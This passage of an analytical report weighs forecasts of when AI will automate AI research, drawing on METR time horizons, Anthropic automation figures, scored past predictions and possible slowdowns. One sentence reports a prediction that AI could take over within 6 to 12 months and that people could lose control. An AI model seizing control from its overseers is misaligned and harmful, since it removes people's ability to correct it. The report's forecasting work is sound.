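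Naam tries to measure the gap with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He used the models' benchmark scores to estimate their METR horizons at 80% reliability. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

That is good evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of job one can hand to an agent. The size of the gap is less certain, because one figure comes from a company's internal measurements and the other from estimates based on a different set of tests. Impossible or badly described tasks also make 80% reliability much harder to reach. If nobody could do 15% of the real tasks, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

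### Forecasts for 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

The main reason for the change was METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

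| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much software research speeds up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report, at a constant rate of growth | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own simulation that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

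The close agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speedup, or METR misjudged the cause of the faster progress, several of these dates would be too early.

The February date is the least robust. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The researchers kept only the runs in which it did. That is the right update if the model is basically correct, but such a surprising result also suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case those runs are a poor guide. The forecast also gets later when the runs must match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for what they had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

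The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated similar dates from Anthropic's automation figures. Mowshowitz quotes his projection that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of the year. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps growing by about 25 percentage points every six months, as it did up to August, it will reach 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August 2027.

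Leading a piece of work is different from doing it without people. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy in August, so there was no trend in fully autonomous work to extend. The last step to full automation could come quickly, but a rise in the share of work that Claude leads under human supervision is only indirect evidence that full automation is coming.

Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if developers did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also describes a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. That prediction concerns people losing control, which needn't happen at the same time as full automation of research.

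### Later dates

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

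Models' progress in mathematics is good evidence that they can go from weak to expert in a field within months. It is less clear that they will improve as quickly at AI research, because no proof checker can verify a choice of research direction.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on November 27, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median forecast for full automation was 2040. He had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so adding many AI researchers would speed it up less than their number suggests.

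A 20% chance before 2029 is consistent with a median of 2040, because the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Erdil and Mowshowitz both take an early arrival seriously and differ mainly in how likely they think it is.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts, which polled 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

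When the 2023 survey asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same ability. Some of that gap may be the time it takes to adopt a technology after it exists, but it also shows how strongly a forecast can depend on how the question is worded.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
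|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | More than 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | The measurable milestones in *AI 2027* | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November, on harder tasks |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | The same 27 hours |
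| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times, by METR's central estimates |

Amodei was months too early, though he didn't specify whose code he meant. The software company that doubled its output labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written in spring 2026, roughly a year after his prediction. That company and Anthropic use AI unusually heavily, so most of the industry was probably further behind.

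Cotra's forecast is hard to score because METR changed its tasks. In January her median forecast for the horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised her guess to over 100. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours, they would have reached about 75 hours by late November, but the estimate from the new tasks was 27 hours.

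Either the old figure was too high or an hour of the new tasks is harder than an hour of the old ones. Both are plausible, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the new set includes more open-ended work. Cotra's January and March forecasts both concerned the kind of task in the old set, so the new figure doesn't show that the first was right and the second wrong.

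Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is below METR's central estimates, but METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast, which is within Greenblatt's range.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measures in their scenario had advanced more slowly than they predicted. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

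In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as 6 to 18 months, which fits Amodei's prediction.

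An earlier forecasting tournament supports the claim about superforecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts said 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Moving every forecast earlier for that reason would be risky. The past forecasts covered the same few years and often missed the same advances, so they provide far fewer independent tests than forecasts. Most were also about tasks with checkable answers, and a forecaster who underestimated progress on those tasks might still be right about research as a whole.

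### What could slow the trend

Developers can't keep increasing every kind of training as fast as they have. Much recent progress in code and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the training on checkable problems described earlier. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an online analysis, argues that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing power. If the share is 5%, a developer can increase reinforcement learning tenfold without more hardware by raising the share to 50%. After that, it can at most double without more hardware.

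The analysis expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means roughly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers to slow, though AI's contribution to research could make up for this.

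Experiments need chips too. By Greenblatt's rough formula from the previous section, raising researcher uplift from 10 to 100 with a fixed supply of chips would increase the speed of research from about 3.5 to 12.6 times the original. But the formula assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments without limit, and nobody has tested the formula at such extremes. If some experiments can't be avoided or shortened, the time they take will limit how fast research can go.

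Diminishing returns decide whether research by AI keeps speeding up after that. Suppose the hardware stays fixed, AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles how much research gets done each month. Each further doubling of efficiency also needs more research than the last, because people and models find the easy ideas first. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months:

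| Doublings of efficiency for each doubling of total research so far | Time for the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4, 3.2, 2.5 and 2 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 and 4 months |
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2 and 9.7 months |

Progress accelerates without new hardware only in the first case, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only singularity is possible. In the last case, progress would slow down unless developers added chips, even if AI did all the research. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but that evidence comes from the recent past, when people still led most of the work and the company could keep adding computing power.

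Models' weak judgment about what to research could delay full automation even if chips and ideas are plentiful. The length of checkable tasks that models can complete could keep doubling while their skill at choosing research directions improves much more slowly. Newsroom America notes that this skill is harder to train with reinforcement learning.

The 2027 forecasts depend heavily on AI's research judgment. In the runs that Lifland and colleagues kept, that judgment typically already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations its models designed was useful, or with Anthropic's own test, in which models seldom improved on researchers' strong choices. If models' judgment is still well below a median researcher's, AI must have sped up Anthropic's progress in other ways, such as faster coding and many more experiments,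 and the February 2027 date loses much of its support.
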